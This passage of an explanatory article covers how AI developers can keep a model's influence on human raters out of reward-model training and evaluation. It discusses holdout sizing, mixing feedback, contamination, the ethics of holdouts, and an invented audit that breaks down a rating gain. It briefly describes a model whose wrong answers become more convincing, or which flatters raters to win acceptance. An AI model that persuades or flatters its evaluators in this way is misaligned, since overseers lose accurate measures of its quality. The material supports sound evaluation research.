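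These results depend on several assumptions:

- The uninfluenced risk changes over time. If it doesn't, the hospital should keep its first score.
- The change is gradual, so a score fitted to recent patients stays accurate for a while. For AI ratings, a competitor's release could break this assumption overnight.
- The error shrinks toward zero as the holdout grows. A model too simple to fit the truth would keep some error however many people the developer held out.
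- A score closer to the uninfluenced risk leads to better outcomes.
- The score has no effect on people in the holdout.

The fourth assumption is the weakest part of the analogy with AI. A woman either develops pre-eclampsia or doesn't, but a rating is an opinion. A holdout recovers only a(x), what people would say without the model's influence, and even people the model hasn't influenced can like a bad answer.

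### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. For N people, of whom n are held out, the expected cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without the model, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person with a model trained on feedback from n held-out people. Strictly, the held-out people bear their cost one period before the others benefit.

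In an invented example, N = 10,000, k₁ = 1 and k₂(n) = 0.4 + 60/n. Even a perfectly trained model would leave a cost of 0.4 per person, and 60/n is the additional cost of training on limited data:

| People held out | Cost for them | Cost for everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 4,940 | 5,440 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,140 | 5,140 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,440 | 5,440 |
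| 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 | 5,940 |

The best number of people to hold out is 1,000. At that size, holding out one more person leaves that person 0.54 worse off and everyone else 0.54 better off in total. With only 100 people held out, the model is so poor that the total is the same as if nobody used it. Holding out 3,000 makes the total 800 worse than the optimum, a much smaller mistake than holding out 100, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring on the large side.

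In this example the best size is 10√N, so a service with a million users should hold out 10,000 of them, or 1% instead of 10%. Small developers have to hold out a larger share of their users.

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume about 400,000 pregnancies over five years and recommend a holdout of around 12,000, or 3%. They estimate a risk of 2.354% for women in the holdout and 2.034% for women who get the updated score. For a holdout of 12,684, the size that one of their two methods favored, that means about 40 more cases than if those women had also had the updated score. The whole plan would lead to over 1,200 fewer cases than if no one had a score. They didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

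An AI developer would find k₂(n) harder to estimate. It could train reward models on subsets of an earlier holdout and see how quickly their errors fall as the subsets grow, but it would still have to decide how much an error in predicting someone's taste matters.

### Mixing influenced and uninfluenced feedback

Most developers would be reluctant to throw away ratings from nearly all their users. Suppose a developer instead trains on a mixture in which a share p of the ratings comes from people the model hasn't reached. In Hardt's model, the average rating of an item becomes

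p·a(x) + (1 − p)[a(x) + β(x)h(x)] = a(x) + (1 − p)β(x)h(x).

Mixing therefore reduces the influence from β to (1 − p)β, and the stable score becomes a/(1 − (1 − p)β). For items A and B from the earlier example, where people without exposure prefer A by 0.5 to 0.4 but the loop ends up ranking B first, the stable scores are:

| Share of unreached feedback | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.625 | 0.800 |
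| 10% | 0.610 | 0.727 |
| 25% | 0.588 | 0.640 |
| 41% | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 50% | 0.556 | 0.533 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.400 |

A regains first place only when p exceeds about 41%. If a developer holds out 5% of its users and pools everyone's ratings, it would have to weight each held-out rating about 13 times as heavily as the others to reach that share. Even at 50%, A leads by only 0.02 instead of 0.10. A developer starting from the old stable point would then need two rounds of retraining to put A ahead. Training on unreached feedback alone restores the right order and scores in the first round.

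The argument for mixing in influenced ratings is that small holdouts are noisy. With 20 yes-or-no ratings per item from unreached people, A would beat B only about 75% of the time, compared with about 98% with 200 ratings. Adding influenced ratings reduces the noise, but in this example it also pulls the average toward the wrong answer, and adding more of them won't correct that. If the holdout is too small, enlarging it is safer.

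Data that a model has influenced can still be useful for retraining. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how far a model's performance on a sample can differ from its performance on the wider population when its predictions affect either group. They find that retraining on distorted samples can improve these guarantees, but they also find a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A better guarantee about prediction errors doesn't ensure that A ranks above B, so a developer who wants people's uninfluenced preferences still needs a holdout.

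Mixing works much better in another loop that Hardt analyzes, in which a language model trains partly on human text and partly on its own output. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the human text by the share of text that the model wrote. Even when that share is 90%, the distance halves about every seven rounds and shrinks toward zero. The model's own text only reproduces its current behavior, so only the human text changes it. Influenced raters, however, add the model's influence to their own opinions, and that influence never averages out. A developer therefore can't infer from research on synthetic text that a little fresh human feedback is enough.

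A reward model trained only on the holdout will probably predict current users' ratings less well than one trained on those users, and the developer shouldn't treat this as a defect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical prediction model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because its deployment changed nothing. For ratings, a lack of change would be good news, because if a reward model trained on unreached people fits everyone else equally well, the assistant has probably had little influence on them, and the developer can use all the ratings.

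### When the influence leaks into the holdout

A doctor who has used a risk score for years may learn which patients it flags and treat similar patients the same way when no score is available. The holdout then no longer shows what care would be like without the score's influence. Raters can likewise carry over a model's patterns, as people did in the tissue-sample experiments after the AI was removed.

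The algebra is the same as for mixing. If held-out raters have absorbed a fraction c of the model's influence, training on them alone gives a stable score of a/(1 − cβ). With c = 0.3, A's lead over B shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. Once c exceeds about 0.59, B scores higher again, even though the developer has used only feedback from the holdout, as the procedure requires.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider such contamination a serious concern for risk scores. They argue that if the change in doctors' behavior lasts, it is part of the drift that the next score should follow. That is reasonable when the goal is to predict what will happen to a patient under current care, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what people would prefer without the model, because the holdout is supposed to keep out lasting changes in preferences caused by the model.

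Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' other suggestion is more useful here. They propose assigning some staff only to held-out cases and the rest only to ordinary ones. For AI feedback, this means raters who work with the model's suggestions never rate held-out items. The separation has to continue from one round to the next, since they note that it works only if changes in staff behavior don't carry over into the following period. If a company moved experienced raters into the holdout to save on recruitment, those raters would bring the model's influence into the held-out ratings.

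Raters who share an office or a chat channel also pick up each other's habits, so it may be necessary to assign whole teams rather than individuals. Assigning teams reduces the independent information in the ratings. If teams have 50 members and 5% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between teams, 100 raters in two teams provide about as much information as 29 independent raters.

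### The objection to withholding help

A holdout deliberately denies some people a tool that the developer believes would help them, for the benefit of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this objection for patients in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They point out that the usual justification for a randomized drug trial, that doctors don't know which treatment is better, doesn't apply. A hospital normally updates a predictive score because it already expects the score to help, and patients would reasonably expect their doctor to use it.

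Asking for volunteers respects people's choices, but volunteers differ from everyone else, so a score fitted to them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random gives neighbors the same care, but care then varies from one hospital or region to another. Chislett and colleagues see a statistical advantage in simple random selection, which normally happens without individual consent.

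They reply that every available choice violates some ethical principle. Without updates, a score becomes less accurate for everyone, but updating it on patients it has influenced can give false reassurance to those at highest risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use a holdout, because a holdout confines the harm to a limited group.

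That argument is convincing only when the held-out people face a small and tolerable risk. Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems. A Scottish score called SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions over the coming year. They consider a holdout defensible for SPARRA, since a family doctor who doesn't see the score can still judge the patient's risk. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. They argue that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent and however much it improved the next version.

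Most holdouts for AI feedback look more like the first case. Paid raters can work without suggestions, and the developer can tell them so in advance and pay them the same for slower work. Among the public, giving some users a different assistant for writing emails does little harm, but withholding a fix for dangerous medical advice would be hard to justify. A developer should give everyone safety fixes and choose a new group each time, so that the same people aren't repeatedly disadvantaged.

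### What unassisted people miss

Keeping the model away from raters can also make their feedback worse. Many answers are too long or technical for a person to judge without help, and the earlier experiments showed that good suggestions can help people catch errors.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a direct comparison of what such help is worth for training. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of preference data, each under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model:

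| What annotators had | Improvement in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search engines and leading language models | 3.2 points |

By this measure, unassisted labels were worth an eighth as much as labels made with the full procedure. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from search and how much from the language models. It also doesn't show whether annotators had begun to adopt the models' preferences, since a reward model could score better on a test while also learning to favor AI-written prose.

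More raters can make up for some of the loss. If unassisted people pick the better of two answers 60% of the time and assisted people 75%, it takes about eight times as many unassisted votes to identify the better answer with the same confidence. Adding raters works only if people err independently. When nearly everyone misses the same subtle bug in a program, a larger holdout only adds false confidence that the program is fine.

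Held-out raters can have help as long as it doesn't come from the model under evaluation. They can use a search engine, run the code, or read selected quotations like those in the DeepMind experiment. Help from another company's model is riskier, because that model would influence the raters instead, and the two models may have similar styles.

A developer who can find only a limited number of people the model has not reached should save them for matters of opinion, such as whether a reply is too gushing, and leave checkable facts to tests or assisted experts. People can judge tone fairly well without assistance, and a model's influence on judgments of tone is the hardest to detect afterward.

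## Using the guards together to decompose one rating gain

A holdout keeps the model's influence out of the next version, but the developer still must decide whether the current version is better than the last one. The developer can split a rise in ratings into its parts by running several guards in the same round.

### An invented audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. In round one, before anyone has worked with the model, raters who see no suggestions accept 60% of version 1's answers. The developer saves a random sample of these answers. Over the next few months, a randomly chosen half of the rater pool works with version 1 while the other half rates another company's model. In round two, the tool shows suggestions to a random half of the exposed raters:

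| Raters in round two | Answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, with suggestions | Version 2 | 75% |
| Exposed, without suggestions | Version 2 | 70% |
| Unexposed, without suggestions | Version 2 | 66% |
| Unexposed, without suggestions | Saved from version 1 | 57% |

A developer who compared only the first row with round one would report a gain of 15 points. But each row differs from the next in one respect, so subtracting them one at a time separates the causes. The last column gives the 95% margin if every percentage comes from 1,000 independent ratings:

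| Part of the rise | Calculation | Points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion effect | 75 − 70 | +5 | ±3.9 |
| Exposure effect | 70 − 66 | +4 | ±4.1 |
| Apparent quality gain | 66 − 57 | +9 | ±4.2 |
| Shared drift | 57 − 60 | −3 | ±4.3 |
| Total | 75 − 60 | +15 | ±4.1 |

In terms of Hardt's model, the suggestion and exposure effects are part of the deployed model's influence on ratings, while the quality gain and shared drift are changes in the ratings people would give without that influence.

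Even with 1,000 ratings per group, the exposure effect and the shared drift could both be zero. Their errors are also linked to those of neighboring steps, because neighboring steps are calculated from a shared number. If the 66% is two points too high by chance, the exposure effect will be two points too small and the quality gain two points too large.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

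- The rater pools are comparable. If the company hired stricter people between the rounds, the fall from 60% to 57% reflects the hiring and not a change in standards.
- Chance, not the raters themselves, decided who worked with the model and who saw suggestions.
- Both versions answered the same mix of tasks, ideally the same prompts. Easier prompts for version 2 would look like a quality gain.
- The effects add, so that suggestions raise acceptance by the same number of points among exposed and unexposed raters.

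### When correctness rises by only 4 points

Now suppose experts check both sets of answers and find 60% of version 1's and 64% of version 2's correct. Correctness rose by 4 points, while acceptance by unexposed raters rose by 9.

The unexplained part is larger than the remaining 5 points, because raters reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 saved answers from version 1, unexposed raters accept 480 of the 600 correct ones and 90 of the 400 wrong ones. If they accepted correct and wrong answers from version 2 at the same rates, they would accept 593 out of 1,000. Better correctness therefore explains only 2.3 of the 9 points. The table shows two ways in which the other 6.7 could arise:

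| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 480 of 600 (80%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 570 |
| Version 2, wrong answers more convincing | 512 of 640 (80%) | 148 of 360 (41%) | 660 |
| Version 2, correct answers more appealing | 579 of 640 (90%) | 81 of 360 (22.5%) | 660 |

In the second row, the model has become better at persuading people who have never worked with it. In the third, it may have become clearer, more complete or more tactful, which are real improvements that a correctness check doesn't measure. It may also just flatter people more while giving correct answers. The developer can tell which row fits better by counting acceptances separately for correct and wrong answers, but telling tact from flattery also requires deciding what the product should be like.

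Other explanations are possible. The experts may have made mistakes, or the unexposed raters may have come to like version 2's style through other AI products. Chance could also account for much of the 5-point difference between the two gains, which has a margin of error of about ±4 points.

### When the effects don't add

The audit had no unexposed raters who saw suggestions. If the effects add, such raters would accept 66 + 5 = 71% of version 2's answers. Suppose the developer tests this and the result is 68%:

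| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Suggestion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed raters | 66% | 68% | 2 |
| Exposed raters | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| Exposure effect | 4 | 7 | |

Removing the suggestions first splits the 9-point drop from 75% to 66% into a suggestion effect of 5 points and an exposure effect of 4, as before. Replacing the exposed raters first gives an exposure effect of 7 points and a suggestion effect of 2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 3 of the 9 points come from an interaction, meaning they appear only when exposure and suggestions occur together, perhaps because people who have worked with the model trust its suggestions more.

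The developer could split the 3 points evenly, but the split would be a convention, not a finding. Reporting 2 points for suggestions alone, 4 for exposure alone and 3 for the combination is clearer. For practical decisions, the developer needs the relevant row or column. Hiding suggestions from the current team would lower acceptance by 5 points, and bringing in unexposed raters while keeping the suggestions would lower it by 7. Doing both would lower it by 9, not the sum of 12. The apparent quality gain remains 9 in every case because it is calculated only from the ratings of unexposed raters without suggestions.

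Psychologists use a similar arrangement, the Solomon four-group design from 1949, to find out whether taking a test before a treatment changes how people respond to the treatment. Researchers randomly assign people to take the first test and get the treatment, take only the test, get only the treatment, or do neither. Everyone takes the final test. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, put the four final averages in a two-by-two table and test whether the treatment's effect is the same with and without the first test. In the audit, the corresponding calculation is (75 − 70) − (68 − 66) = 3.

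In the original form of the design, a random half of each group skips the common test given before the exposure. A developer can also use this form to check whether the test affects raters' later verdicts.

Researchers often analyze such experiments in two steps, as in the randomized trial *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*. They first test for an interaction and, if they find none, combine the groups to estimate the treatment's effect. The interaction test has little power in small samples. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, explains that in balanced data the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

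In the audit, detecting the 3-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 7,300 independent ratings in each of the four groups. Detecting the 5-point suggestion effect with the same probability would take about 1,250 in each of two groups. With 1,000 ratings per group, the margin of error on the interaction is ±5.7 points, so failing to detect an interaction wouldn't justify assuming that the effects are additive. Campbell and Stanley thought the extra information might not justify more than twice the effort. A developer who mainly wants to know whether version 2 is better can skip the fourth group and rely on the unexposed raters.

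### Correcting many exposed ratings with a few unexposed ones

Unexposed raters are scarce, while a company may have thousands of ratings from people who already work with its model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to use ratings from both groups. Its method combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements, and the same arithmetic works if exposed raters' ratings replace the predictions.

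Let f be an exposed rater's verdict on an answer and Y an unexposed rater's verdict, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The developer has N answers with only an exposed verdict, and another n with both. The estimate of what unexposed raters would say about all the answers is

(average of f over the N answers) − (average of f − Y over the n answers).

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how far exposed raters depart from unexposed ones. The variance of the estimate is approximately

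var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. Because N is large, the first term usually dominates, so precision depends mostly on how closely the two kinds of verdict match on individual answers.

This example uses version 2 from the audit, without suggestions. Exposed raters accept 70% of 10,000 answers. For another 500 answers, picked at random, the developer collects both an exposed and an unexposed verdict. The exposed rater alone accepts 50 of these, the unexposed rater alone accepts 30, and they agree on the rest. The rectifier is (50 − 30)/500, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated unexposed acceptance rate is 70 − 4 = 66%.

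The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, for yes-or-no verdicts, var(f − Y) is the share of answers on which the two raters disagree minus the square of the rectifier. Here it is 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.158, and the margin is ±3.6 points. The 500 unexposed ratings alone would have given ±4.2 points, so the 10,000 extra ratings made a fairly small improvement.

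They can even make the estimate worse. Two experts in GDPval disagreed on 29% of comparisons. If exposed and unexposed raters disagree that often, the margin grows to ±4.8, because each exposed verdict adds more noise than information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this with a weight λ on the exposed ratings. The estimate becomes

(average of Y) + λ × (average of f over the N answers − average of f over the n answers).

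Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the exposed ratings. The best value is

λ = cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) var(f)],

which is 0.63 in the first case and 0.33 in the second:

| Share of answers on which the raters disagree | Unexposed ratings only | Original method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | ±4.2 | ±3.6 | ±3.3 |
| 29% | ±4.2 | ±4.8 | ±3.9 |

Averaging several exposed raters' verdicts on each answer would help more, since it removes some of the noise from f. All these margins also assume that the ratings are independent, which is too optimistic if a few people supply most of them.

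The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from trusted ratings alone holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that the developer has to estimate the weight λ from the same few trusted ratings. For normally distributed ratings, the weighted method helps only if the correlation between the cheap and trusted ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 trusted ratings. The usual formula can also make the interval too narrow. To correct this, they split the trusted ratings in half and use each half to choose the weight for the other, which raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 ratings.

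Model ratings can still help when the human sample is small, if they are good. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human annotations of search results with judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would give.

A developer comparing two versions needs a separate rectifier for each. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method is algebraically the same as a 1970s survey technique, and that a single pooled correction cancels when one group's average is subtracted from another's. If exposed raters overrate version 1 by 1 point and version 2 by 4, subtracting the same correction from both leaves version 2 with an undeserved 3-point advantage, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this error. A rectifier from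 spring also can't correct autumn ratings if raters have worked with the model in between.

### The correction stops at the unexposed raters' opinion

Prediction-powered inference treats the unexposed ratings as correct (the software calls them "gold"), so it estimates whatever those ratings measure. If version 2's wrong answers fool unexposed raters, the estimate will reflect their mistakes. In the audit, it would recover the 9-point gain with a smaller margin of error, even if most of that gain came from persuasion.

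Verified labels on some of the answers allow a second correction. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, study data with three levels, in which every item has a cheap automated score, a random sample also has ordinary human labels, and a random part of that sample has a verdict from an expert. These levels could correspond to exposed ratings, unexposed ratings and gold labels. In its simplest form, the calculation subtracts one more average:

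70% − 4 − 2 = 64%.

The 4 is the average difference between exposed and unexposed verdicts, and the 2 is the average difference between unexposed verdicts and gold labels. The result estimates how many answers are correct, not how many answers people would accept. Chew and Williams' full method also learns to predict the expert's verdict from the other information. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with expert verdicts alone, provided the ordinary labels contained useful information.

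The developer can send more disputed answers than undisputed ones to the experts, as long as every answer in the sample has a known chance of selection and the calculation accounts for those chances. Checking only the disputed answers would miss wrong answers that convinced both raters. The experts' own errors will still affect the final figure.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that a developer can combine several kinds of imperfect raters instead of using gold labels if the raters' errors are independent given the true label and the item's recorded features. Persuasion easily breaks that condition, because a convincing invented statistic can fool both exposed and unexposed raters. The method would then work only if the recorded features captured what made the answer convincing.

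### What each guard covers

In the table, "detects" means that a guard shows a change has happened, and "removes" means that it gives a comparison of the two versions without that change:

| Guard | Shared drift | Exposure effect | Suggestion effect | Persuasion on first contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rated anchor items | Detects and removes | Detects and removes in part | Misses | Misses |
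| Gold labels for both versions' answers | Removes | Removes | Removes | Detects and removes |
| Frozen AI judge | Removes | Removes | Removes | Misses |
| Unexposed raters without suggestions | Removes | Detects and removes | Removes | Misses |
| Suggestions hidden at random | Misses | Misses | Detects and removes | Misses |
| Retraining on a holdout | Misses | Keeps out of training | Keeps out of training | Misses |

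Anchors alone can't be used to distinguish shared drift from an exposure effect. Gold labels have the best row in the table, but they apply only to qualities that someone can verify. The entries for unexposed raters hold only if those raters rate both versions in the same weeks. A frozen AI judge has biases of its own.

### The first guard on a small budget

If a rating tool displays the model's suggestions, the developer should start by turning them off for evaluation, which requires no extra ratings. The developer can measure the effect of the suggestions later, but leaving that effect in the score is risky, as the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed.

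A set of anchor items is the first guard to add, because shared drift has stronger evidence behind it than any other change in how people rate AI. At the monthly rate that Chen and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena, "both are bad" votes on unchanged models would rise by about ten points between a spring and an autumn evaluation. Comparison with other frozen models removed most of the drift. Nobody has measured the exposure effect on chatbot raters at close to that scale.

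Anchors are also cheap, because existing raters can score them during normal work. A developer who doesn't save version 1's answers and their ratings now will have no baseline in autumn. If money for unexposed raters becomes available later, those raters can score the same saved answers.

With 2,000 ratings available in round two, the developer could collect 1,000 for version 2's answers and 1,000 for the anchors, giving a margin of error of about ±4 points on the difference. Spreading the ratings over all four groups in the audit would widen the margin on every comparison to about ±6 points, too wide to detect most of the audit's effects.

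A developer who relies on side-by-side choices should instead pay first for a small group of unexposed raters to compare the two versions' answers, because shared drift affects side-by-side choices less. For a product where a wrong answer could injure someone, gold labels should come first, even if they cover only a few hundred answers, because they are the only guard in the table that can detect a wrong answer that everyone finds convincing.
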